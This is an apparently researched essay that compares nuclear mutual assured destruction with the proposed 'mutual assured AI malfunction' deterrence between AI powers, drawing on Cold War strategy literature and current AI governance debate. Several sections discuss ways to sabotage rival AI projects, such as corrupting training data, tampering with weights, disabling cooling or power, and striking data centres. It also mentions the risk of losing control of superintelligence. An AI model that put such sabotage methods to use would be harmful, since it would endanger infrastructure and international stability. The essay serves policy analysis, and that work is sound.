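# Mutual assured destruction as a model for deterrence between rival AI powers

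## What was mutual assured destruction, and what is being compared with it?

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. By most accounts, the United States and the Soviet Union were in this condition from the 1960s, and many strategists credit it with keeping them out of a direct war. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed a counterpart for artificial intelligence. The United States and China would each expect the other to sabotage any project that came close to AI dominance. Whether a condition that restrained the use of nuclear arsenals can also restrain AI projects depends on how MAD worked, and strategists still disagree about that.

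### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making the expected harm, or the chance of failure, too high. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described deterrence theory as a theory of the "skillful nonuse of military forces". He stressed that the rival has to believe the threat, which is hard when carrying it out would also hurt the state that made it. The threat also needs an implied promise not to carry it out if the rival complies, because a state that expects destruction either way has no reason to comply.

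A government that fears an invasion can fortify its border so that the invader expects to fail, which is called deterrence by denial. It can also threaten to bomb the invader's cities, so that even a successful invasion would leave the invader worse off. This is deterrence by punishment, and MAD relied on it almost entirely. Neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, and in the 1972 ABM Treaty both agreed to limit their missile defences.

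A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the rival, and a second strike is the retaliation by whatever forces survive it. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, explained in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that "first-strike capability" normally means the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not just to fire first. A country with thousands of missiles may therefore lack first-strike capability, if its rival could absorb them all and still retaliate.

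Strategists also distinguish preventive attacks from preemptive ones. A preventive attack responds to a danger that the attacker expects later, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a bomb. A preemptive attack responds to a danger that the attacker thinks is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border. A confrontation has crisis stability when neither side has an incentive to attack first. Deterrence can hold in ordinary times and fail in a crisis, because a government that thinks war is coming anyway compares striking first with being struck first, rather than with staying at peace.

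### Retaliation is not automatic

In the late 1950s, most Western commentators supposed that two nuclear powers deterred each other simply by having the bomb, a belief summed up by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle. Albert Wohlstetter (1958) attacked this belief in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and *Foreign Affairs* printed his argument in January 1959. He thought officials were wrongly trying to match the number of Soviet bombers and rockets, when "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it."

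Wohlstetter gave his best illustration in reply to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. Wohlstetter assumed that the bombers were at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a direct hit, and calculated that each had about one chance in a million of surviving the attack. An attacker would consider how many bombs were likely to reach it after its strike, rather than how many the defender owned before the war, as Rovere had done.

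Wohlstetter listed six hurdles between owning a weapon and retaliating with it. The force has to operate in peacetime, year after year, at a bearable cost and without accidents. It has to survive the attack. Commanders have to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The aircraft or missiles need the range to reach enemy territory, and they have to penetrate its defences and destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. If each weapon had a 70 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, only about 17 per cent would destroy their targets. The attacker can also study the defender's performance at every hurdle and choose when to strike.

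He was unimpressed by the popular remedies. American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month according to the public record, or about 4 per cent of the time, although many people believed that a third of them were in the air at any moment. Dispersing bombers to more bases helped only up to a point, because a new base cost the defender far more than an extra weapon cost the attacker. He expected much of two missiles then in development, Minuteman on land and Polaris on submarines, but warned that neither would guarantee deterrence.

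### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Vulnerable forces create a further danger, which Schelling analysed in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether small fears of this kind would grow between two rational players until they led to an attack that neither wanted.

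He scored peace as 1 for each side, a war that both start at once as 0, and a successful surprise attack as *h* for the attacker and −*h* for the victim. In the table, A's result comes first.

| | B attacks | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 0, 0 | *h*, −*h* |
| **A holds back** | −*h*, *h* | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will attack, whether through error, irrationality or a desire for war that A has failed to see. If A attacks, its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*h*. If A holds back, it gets 1 if B also holds back and −*h* if B attacks, so its expected payoff is (1 − *p*) − *ph*. Holding back is better as long as *p* is less than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, A should therefore hold back when *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.2, holding back is worth 0.7 to A and attacking is worth 0.4. At *p* = 0.8, holding back is worth −0.2 and attacking is worth 0.1, so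 A attacks. B can make the same calculation, so it attacks too.

In this model, both sides hold back below the threshold and both attack above it, so fear does not build up gradually. The spiral appeared only when Schelling added warning systems, whose operators may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. For a given budget, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives its rival good reason to act on weaker evidence too.

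Making a surprise attack less likely to succeed also weakens the incentive to launch one. If an attack succeeds only with probability *q*, its expected value falls from *h* to *qh*, and the threshold rises to 1 − *qh*. Take a government that values victory at 2, twice as much as peace. If it were certain of success, it would attack even a rival it trusted completely. If it expects to succeed one time in four, it holds back unless it thinks the rival is more likely than not to attack. Schelling drew the odd conclusion that a state may do well to pay for improvements to its enemy's alert system, or to visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, and who should each be willing to buy the other a padlock if he cannot afford one.

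He developed this idea in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), where he compared a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. This led to the uncomfortable conclusion that weapons that could kill civilians but could not hit the enemy's strategic forces were stabilising, because they gave neither side a reason to strike first.

### Submarines, silos and the arithmetic of survival

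During the 1960s both superpowers made their forces much harder to destroy. They put some missiles in hardened underground silos, spaced far enough apart that one warhead could not destroy two, and others on submarines hidden at sea. By September 1967 the United States had, by McNamara's count, 1,000 Minuteman launchers below ground; 41 Polaris submarines with 656 launchers, most of them at sea at any time; and about 600 long-range bombers, roughly 40 per cent of them on high alert.

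The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which accompanied McNamara's plans for the 1968 budget, showed how the need to survive a Soviet attack changed the relative cost of American missiles. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on a Minuteman II and $14.2 million on a Polaris missile. When his staff counted only the payload that would work reliably after a heavy Soviet attack, Polaris was cheaper, at $31.8 million against $62 million for Minuteman. The memorandum also estimated that the Soviet Union had 168 to 218 long-range missiles in hardened launchers in 1966 and forecast 630 to 900 for 1971. McNamara read the new Soviet silos as a sign that Moscow feared an American first strike, and he advised Johnson to take that fear into account.

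Deciding how much surviving force was enough was partly a budget question, because the armed services kept asking for more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, remembered him repeatedly asking where the ceiling was. McNamara settled on a standard he called assured destruction. After a Soviet first strike, the United States should still be able to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon office that did the calculations, later described these figures as McNamara's judgement, which the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their account gives the office's estimates that 100 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million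 people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. Beyond that, each additional warhead added less and less destruction.

Suppose a country has 1,000 one-megaton warheads and an attacker destroys 90 per cent of them. By these estimates, if the remaining 100 all arrived, the attacker would lose 37 million people, more than the Soviet Union lost in the Second World War, and most of its industry. The reply would pass McNamara's industrial test but fail his population test. To pass both, the defender would need 200 warheads to arrive, so at least 20 per cent of its force would have to survive, or it would have to start with 2,000 warheads if the attacker still destroyed 90 per cent. Wohlstetter's later hurdles raise the requirement further, because a warhead that survives may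 still fail to reach its target.

A hundred warheads would almost certainly deter anyway, since it is hard to name a gain that would justify 37 million deaths. McNamara set his test higher because he thought planners should assume the worst plausible case. But the number does matter when very few warheads survive. Wohlstetter thought that if an attacker destroyed 99 per cent of them and ten remained, quite modest civil defence could keep the damage tolerable. A first strike therefore has to be almost perfect to be useful, and the attacker can't be sure that it will be before launching it.

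Assured destruction was an American planning standard, and it became mutual because the Soviet Union could inflict similar destruction on the United States. McNamara's staff estimated that even if the United States struck first in 1971, the Soviet reply could kill 28 per cent of Americans. In his memorandum, McNamara considered forces that would keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible Soviet attack, but he rejected the idea as probably infeasible. The strategist Donald Brennan, a critic, coined the mocking acronym MAD.

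Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), explained how all-out nuclear war would differ from the terrible wars before it. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than if they had let Germany win, so fighting made sense. An all-out nuclear war would be worse than any concession that avoided it. It could also be over in hours or days, which might leave the losing side no time to ask for terms.

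A government whose own cities are open to attack has little reason to retaliate massively against anything less than a massive attack, so the threat to do so was still weak. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of general war instead of certain retaliation. In a *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's work, Francis Gavin describes a paper that Schelling wrote during the 1961 crisis over West Berlin, which President Kennedy read. In it, Schelling argued that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to raise the danger of general war so that Moscow would back down, and that destroying the target was incidental. Gavin points out that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a limited signal for the start of the general war it was meant to prevent, and fired everything they had.

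MAD also failed to deter a good deal of fighting. Jervis noted that Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along their border when both countries had nuclear weapons, and that Syria nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights in 1973. Some strategists have argued that a nuclear stalemate makes smaller wars safer to start, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder called the stability-instability paradox.

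### Did the superpowers ever accept it?

Jervis's 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* is the fullest statement of what should follow from mutual vulnerability, the condition in which neither side can protect itself against the other's attack. He argued that once both sides have secure second-strike forces, neither can win, so extra weapons bring no advantage, crises become rare and the status quo is easy to keep. On this view, summed up in the slogan that MAD is a fact, not a policy, leaders have to live with vulnerability whatever their doctrine.

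Jervis knew that governments did not behave as if they believed it. He quoted Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, who worried in 1968 that the Soviet Union might not be deterred if it could recover from a nuclear war several times faster than the United States. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 asked for forces that would leave America in noticeably better shape than its enemy. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to the roundtable on his book, adds the examples of Ronald Reagan's pursuit of missile defence and George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Jervis attributed this behaviour to "conventionalization", the habit of thinking about nuclear war with ideas left over from earlier wars.

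A newer group of scholars thinks the leaders had good reasons. Brendan Green went through some 20,000 pages of American documents for *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), which covers 1969 to 1979, and concluded that US officials never regarded the stalemate as permanent. As Scott Sagan explains in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable* on the book, these officials bought weapons designed to destroy Soviet missiles before launch. They used arms control to cap the number of weapons, because they feared the Soviet command economy would outbuild them, but did not limit improvements in quality, where America was ahead. They also doubted that Moscow accepted its own vulnerability. US intelligence analysts judged in a 1975 estimate that Soviet leaders probably expected their shelters to preserve a political and economic elite through a nuclear war.

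Austin Long and Green challenged the theory's physical basis in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. They found that American intelligence had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, the weapons that most analysts thought safest, with considerable success. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), added that an arsenal's survivability depends on the quality of sensors and the accuracy of missiles. They also argued that a small arsenal can discourage an attack in peacetime but attract one in war. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review essay on these books, gives their example of the modest Soviet force of the 1950s, which made an American attack less likely in peacetime but would have been a prime target once war began.

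In the review forum by Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*, Charles Glaser, a leading defender of the older theory, argues that the balance was never as delicate as Green claims and that Green underrates the military's influence on arms control policy. Sagan gives an example of that influence. A 1974 directive required planners to spare major Soviet cities in a limited war, in the hope that Moscow would do the same. In the 1980s officials discovered that the targeting staff had defined "city" so that the spared cities would have been destroyed anyway. George Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, also disputes Green's account, arguing that its target is a straw man.

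The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Green, Lieber and Press concede that nuclear weapons made major war between nuclear states less likely, and they do not claim that a disarming strike would have been easy or attractive. But their archival evidence refutes the stronger claim that the competition ended once both sides were vulnerable. Fiona Cunningham, another contributor to the H-Diplo forum, reads Green's work as showing that MAD was fragile and that keeping it in place was a policy choice. That seems the best description of the nuclear model. Each side had to keep spending on its second-strike forces, and each kept looking for ways to counter the other's.

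### The terms on the AI side

Nuclear deterrence dealt with finished weapons, which each side could count largely by satellite, while the AI proposal deals with projects and what they might produce if nobody stopped them.

A *model* is a program that developers train on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Its *weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that store what it has learned and determine how it responds to any input. The weights are a computer file, and someone who copies that file has, for most purposes, copied the model. A *training run* is the long computation that sets the weights. For the largest models, it uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

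*Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. A developer with more of it can train larger models, try more experiments and run more copies at once. A *data centre* is the site that houses the chips and supplies their electricity and cooling. The largest draw as much power as a city, so they are hard to hide and slow to replace, but the weights of a model trained in one fit on a few storage drives.

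*Superintelligence* means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions are slightly stricter, such as the one in an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, which requires AI to surpass humans in every cognitive field. Under either definition, a superintelligent system would outdo its makers at science, engineering and strategy, including the design of further AI.

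## What does the AI proposal borrow from nuclear deterrence?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advises governments to deter rivals from seeking AI dominance, keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and compete hard in other areas, such as chip manufacturing and drones. This combination comes from the Cold War policies of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment. The deterrence part is modeled on MAD. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt it makes to dominate AI, a situation the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

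### Why rivals would sabotage a project

A state that is close to building superintelligence will either keep control of the system or lose it. If it keeps control, it may gain a strategic monopoly, which means power over all other states, including the ability to cancel their nuclear deterrents. If it loses control, the system may threaten everyone, including the state's own citizens. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, concluded in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* that other states are in danger either way, so they would probably threaten sabotage or carry it out.

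Rival states might not have long to decide how to respond. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers that builds an AI system as good as they are, then runs 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed. That would amount to the labour of ten million researchers, although the copies would still need chips for their experiments. The proposal's term for this process is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks thought it might produce superintelligence in about a year.

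The argument also depends on sabotage being feasible. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that no defence can currently protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and that attackers have cheaper options. Hackers could quietly degrade a training run, and insiders could tamper with the data or the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They call any such operation a maiming attack and arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder from spying to missile strikes and beyond.

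A government considering a bid for dominance can foresee this and expects to lose the project before it is finished, so it does better not to start. This is mainly deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the bid will fail. The proposal also allows for deterrence by punishment, because a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

### The strategies the authors reject

Some people in the AI industry want no restrictions on developers, chip sales or the release of model weights. They argue that regulation would slow American companies and let China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject this hands-off strategy because it would also give terrorists the means to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and they think attackers have the advantage in both cases.

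Others want the United States to win the AI race outright. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues picture it as a huge computing centre in the American desert, staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites would spot it, and China would see what it was for. Hendrycks also told Frazier and colleagues that the idea depended mainly on a large American lead, which no longer existed by early 2025.

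A decision tree in the proposal sets out four conditions for the American project to succeed. China has to leave it alone, the United States has to stay ahead, its engineers have to control the AI's recursive self-improvement, and the result has to be a decisive weapon. If any condition fails, the tree leads to escalation, a Chinese victory or human extinction. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the project would succeed about 24 per cent of the time. Even then, the United States would have crushed China, which many people would not consider a good outcome.

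The AI proposal treats an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a variant of the monopoly strategy. It compares such a project to the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites the view that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American superiority.

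The remaining option is a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers agree to stop before AI becomes too dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They add that nobody could verify compliance, so each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling's model of surprise attack shows the difference if "race" replaces "attack", so that mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side and racing alone is worth *h*. If *h* is more than 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If *h* is less than 1, it is a trust dilemma, and each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back too. Katzke and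 Futerman think that even the winner of a race would face a high risk of war, loss of control and damage to its own democracy, which implies that *h* is less than 1.

Two works also defend restraint as a matter of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents signs that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more attractive to each. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But restraint is rational in a trust dilemma only if each side thinks the other is unlikely to cheat. The lack of verification therefore remains a serious objection, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges.

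The threat of sabotage would lower *h*, just as a smaller chance of success did in Schelling's surprise attack. If a government values dominance at 2 but expects rivals to disable three out of four bids for it, racing alone is worth only 0.5. Sabotage can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, though this calculation leaves out the risk that the sabotage itself starts a war. The threat of sabotage also doesn't build trust, which requires each side to see what the other is doing.

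### Why they call it the default

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as a situation states are already in, or soon will be, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. They argue that AI projects are easy to spy on and damage, and that states have strong reasons to stop a rival's bid for dominance. States need only recognise this, which doesn't require long treaty negotiations. MAIM would exist alongside MAD as another shared vulnerability.

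The claim resembles the slogan that MAD is a fact, not a policy, and has a similar weakness. The vulnerability may be a fact, but deterrence depends on what governments believe, and a danger they have not noticed will not restrain them. Hendrycks conceded much of this to Frazier and colleagues two weeks after the paper came out. He said he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought in these terms. He expected decision-makers to adopt this view as AI became more capable. "Default" is therefore best read as a forecast of how governments will behave once they take superintelligence seriously.

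### How to keep the standoff stable

The proposal treats deterrence between AI powers as a default that needs deliberate maintenance, as nuclear deterrence did between the superpowers. It suggests that a state acting alone can spy on a rival's AI project or sabotage it. States acting together can verify each other's compliance or install joint off-switches, which would presumably let several governments shut a project down by agreement instead of by force.

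Under the proposal, each side's readiness to sabotage a dangerous AI project should be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other is ready, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Otherwise a government might mistake a limited cyberattack for the opening of a war. The powers should therefore discuss the escalation ladder in advance, as nuclear rivals did.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states develop more cyberattacks that could disable an AI project without bombing it, such as corrupting data or interfering with cooling systems. It sees an advantage in how often training runs go wrong anyway, since this gives an attacker cover. But that cover conflicts with the paper's wish for clarity, because a government that blames a failed run on a software bug has not been warned and learns nothing about where the limits are. The general fear of sabotage might still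 discourage it.

The superpowers put missile silos far from large cities, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes the same for the largest data centres. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the easiest way to stop a data centre may be to disable its power plant, which would also cut off any city that the plant supplies. He linked remote siting to "city avoidance", the Cold War idea of aiming at military bases instead of cities. But MAD worked because cities remained exposed. Under MAIM the threat is to the AI project itself, so protecting civilians does not weaken it, and the AI version is more humane in this respect.

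**Separating dangerous projects from ordinary services.** Most data centres run everyday services, and a government that could not tell them from those used to pursue superintelligence might attack the wrong ones. Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. The proposal's precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory. This precedent is weaker than it looks because the treaty dates from 1992, after the Cold War had ended, and both the United States and Russia have since left it.

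A human inspector who reads a company's code may remember or leak its secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests an alternative it calls speculative, in which an AI system examines the code and commands on site and reports only whether the project complies. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, and each would have reason to suspect the other of tampering with it.

The authors also want to prevent chip smuggling, because they think deterrence works only on reasonably rational governments. Finally, they want the powers to agree not to harden their data centres against attack, on the model of the ABM Treaty.

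### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks and his coauthors do not want the standoff to last for decades. In their conclusion, they hope that countries will grow rich from ordinary uses of AI and see more to gain from trade, and that relations between the powers will improve. The powers could then begin a slow intelligence recursion under joint supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that such a project would come "much later on".

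This ending is close to two ideas that Hendrycks and his co-authors reject. Until it arrives, MAIM amounts to a moratorium on intelligence recursion that states enforce by sabotage, and the final project resembles the international laboratory. They differ from treaty supporters mainly in thinking that states will accept inspections only once they fear sabotage, whereas treaty supporters hope that concern about the risks will be enough. Neither side has much evidence yet, since no major power has opened its leading AI projects to a rival's inspectors.

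### Earlier versions of the idea

Proposals to use force against AI projects are older than MAIM. The best known came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published by *Time* in March 2023, he called for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building one, and that they should fear a violation of the ban more than a war between nations.

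Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence or even for nuclear war. The post *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces his reply, in which he denied that he had meant first use of nuclear weapons. He worried that Russia might miscalculate, believing that a nuclear threat would protect its data centre when the allies were determined to bomb it anyway. Yudkowsky wanted force to back an agreement among states that saw superintelligence as a common danger, whereas in MAIM each state may act for itself, and fear of a rival's success counts as much as fear of an accident.

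Hatz describes how Seth Baum and colleagues used deterrence theory in 2022 to suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. MAIM nearly reverses this idea, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the prospect of such attacks to deter a bid for dominance. MAIM is closer to *The Manhattan Trap*, which argued three months earlier that a race would risk war between great powers.

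### The parallels, and how much rests on them

The table sets out the main parallels that the authors draw.

| Nuclear element | AI counterpart | What the authors say of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured destruction | Mutual ability to disable AI projects | MAIM adds a shared vulnerability and does not replace MAD |
| Early pursuit of a nuclear monopoly | A state-led project to build superintelligence | Rivals will not accept it, so it will give way to deterrence |
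| First strike | A bid for AI dominance | Both are unstable moves that provoke a response |
| Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds | Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and say it does not depend on retaliation |
| Nuclear escalation ladder | Ladder from espionage to wider war | Both sides should understand it in advance |
| ABM Treaty | Agreement not to harden data centres | Even rumours of hardening could cause alarm |
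| Silos far from cities | Data centres in remote places | This keeps cities out of the crossfire |
| Open Skies Treaty | Inspections of AI projects | Openness reduces the risk of attacks on ordinary services |
| Controls on fissile material | Controls on AI chips | Rogue actors may not respond to deterrence |

The fourth row shows the largest difference. A diagram in *Superintelligence Strategy* replaces a nuclear first strike with a bid for AI dominance, so sabotage takes the place of retaliation. Retaliation follows an attack, but sabotage would come before the rival had used its AI against anyone.

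In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his organisation, accept this difference. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say that their argument rests on AI's own features. Hendrycks had made a similar point in the March interview, saying that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD and that there were many differences. He and Khoja compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also set a lower standard of success. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, whereas MAIM need only hold off a destabilising project "for some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

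Defenders of MAIM also answer critics who blame it for the danger of war. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would reduce the danger by giving rivals clearer limits and better information. This is a fair reply to people who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody is racing, but it is less convincing as a defence of particular measures. Having more cyberattacks ready, for example, might tempt a government to sabotage a rival when it would otherwise have waited.

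Khoja suggested in a note that Hendrycks and Khoja's essay perhaps made a better case for AI deterrence than the original paper did. The essay appears to be the latest substantial statement of the proposal by any of its authors. The original paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, has versions dated 7 March and 14 April 2025, and there is no sign of a further revision in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which appeared in October 2026, still cites the original proposal alongside its 2025 critics.

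If the parallel with nuclear deterrence is only a teaching aid, critics cannot refute MAIM just by listing the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. But supporters then cannot cite the long peace between the nuclear powers as evidence that MAIM would work, or justify a ban on hardening data centres simply by pointing to the ABM Treaty, as the original paper came close to doing when it argued "by analogy" for agreements of this kind. The case for MAIM has to rest on claims about AI, above all that a state with superintelligence could overpower rivals that have nuclear weapons.

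## Would superintelligence end nuclear deterrence, as the proposal assumes?

An attack on another nuclear power's AI projects could start a war, so a government would need a very strong reason to launch one. The proposal's reason is that superintelligence might give one state a strategic monopoly, which would require that state to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. If the leading state could not do so, its rivals would be poorer and weaker but could still destroy its cities, so it would have to treat them with care.

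*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this difference into a formula by comparing a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *I* to mount and disarms the rival with probability *π*. If it works, the attacker wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, retaliation does the attacker *D* in damage. Striking breaks even when *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, so the smallest prize that justifies a strike is (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

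Even if the strike costs nothing to mount and has a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize has to be worth at least a ninth of the damage from retaliation. As *π*, the chance of success, falls towards zero, the prize required grows without limit. Retaliation does not deter anyone in the paper's AGI race, because the paper assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser cannot retaliate. MAIM rests on the same assumption.

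### Four routes to a disarmed rival

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI could make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could not hide. They say it could also locate mobile missile launchers, make missile defence nearly perfect, or disable a rival's forces by cyberattack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed all four possibilities in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

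Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, which are very quiet compared with the ocean around them. An AI system could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors. These might include sonar, detectors of the slight disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could carry more sensors into the open ocean. Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. Most drones cannot stay out for long, and some would have to patrol waters that the rival controls. The rival could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker would need to find every submarine, since each may carry as many as 200 warheads.

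Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, and AI is much better suited to finding these. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and an AI system could learn to recognise Chinese launchers from the many pictures of them on parade. Most unclassified studies assume that an attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area would reduce the number of warheads needed per launcher, even without an exact position. The defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

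Missile defence has to track and hit perhaps hundreds of missiles, travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, in under 30 minutes. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But attackers can usually add decoys for less than defenders pay for interceptors. Winter-Levy cited a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

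A cyberattack would cut the links between leaders and their nuclear forces without destroying the weapons. Winter-Levy thinks this is the most plausible way for AI to affect deterrence, and the hardest to assess. He expects it would mainly give an attacker time to hunt down submarines and launchers. Some forces can retaliate without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

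### Fearon's case that retaliation would survive

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most thorough argument against the proposal's premise. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, he argues that to end nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. He thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence. The chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and Perry World House volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

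His main reason is that no country can rehearse finding and destroying every submarine, truck, bomber and hidden warhead of a real enemy at the same moment, even if it can test individual sensors and missiles. The operation would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and there are no past cases from which to estimate its odds of success. A superintelligent system might build a better simulation, but its owners could not check whether the simulation was right.

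Suppose the defender has 100 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent each, that rises to about 90 per cent, and the formula above shows how large a prize would still be needed. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a decoy that fooled the sensors once would probably fool them again. Complete failure of the attack would therefore be less unlikely, and many weapons might survive together.

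Fearon also lists measures a frightened defender could take, most of which need no advanced AI. If a general chooses an attack route by tossing a coin in private, no enemy AI can predict it before the order goes out. Engineers can physically separate command systems from outside networks, and crews can use random codes printed on paper. If the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could put submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would pass underneath any missile shield.

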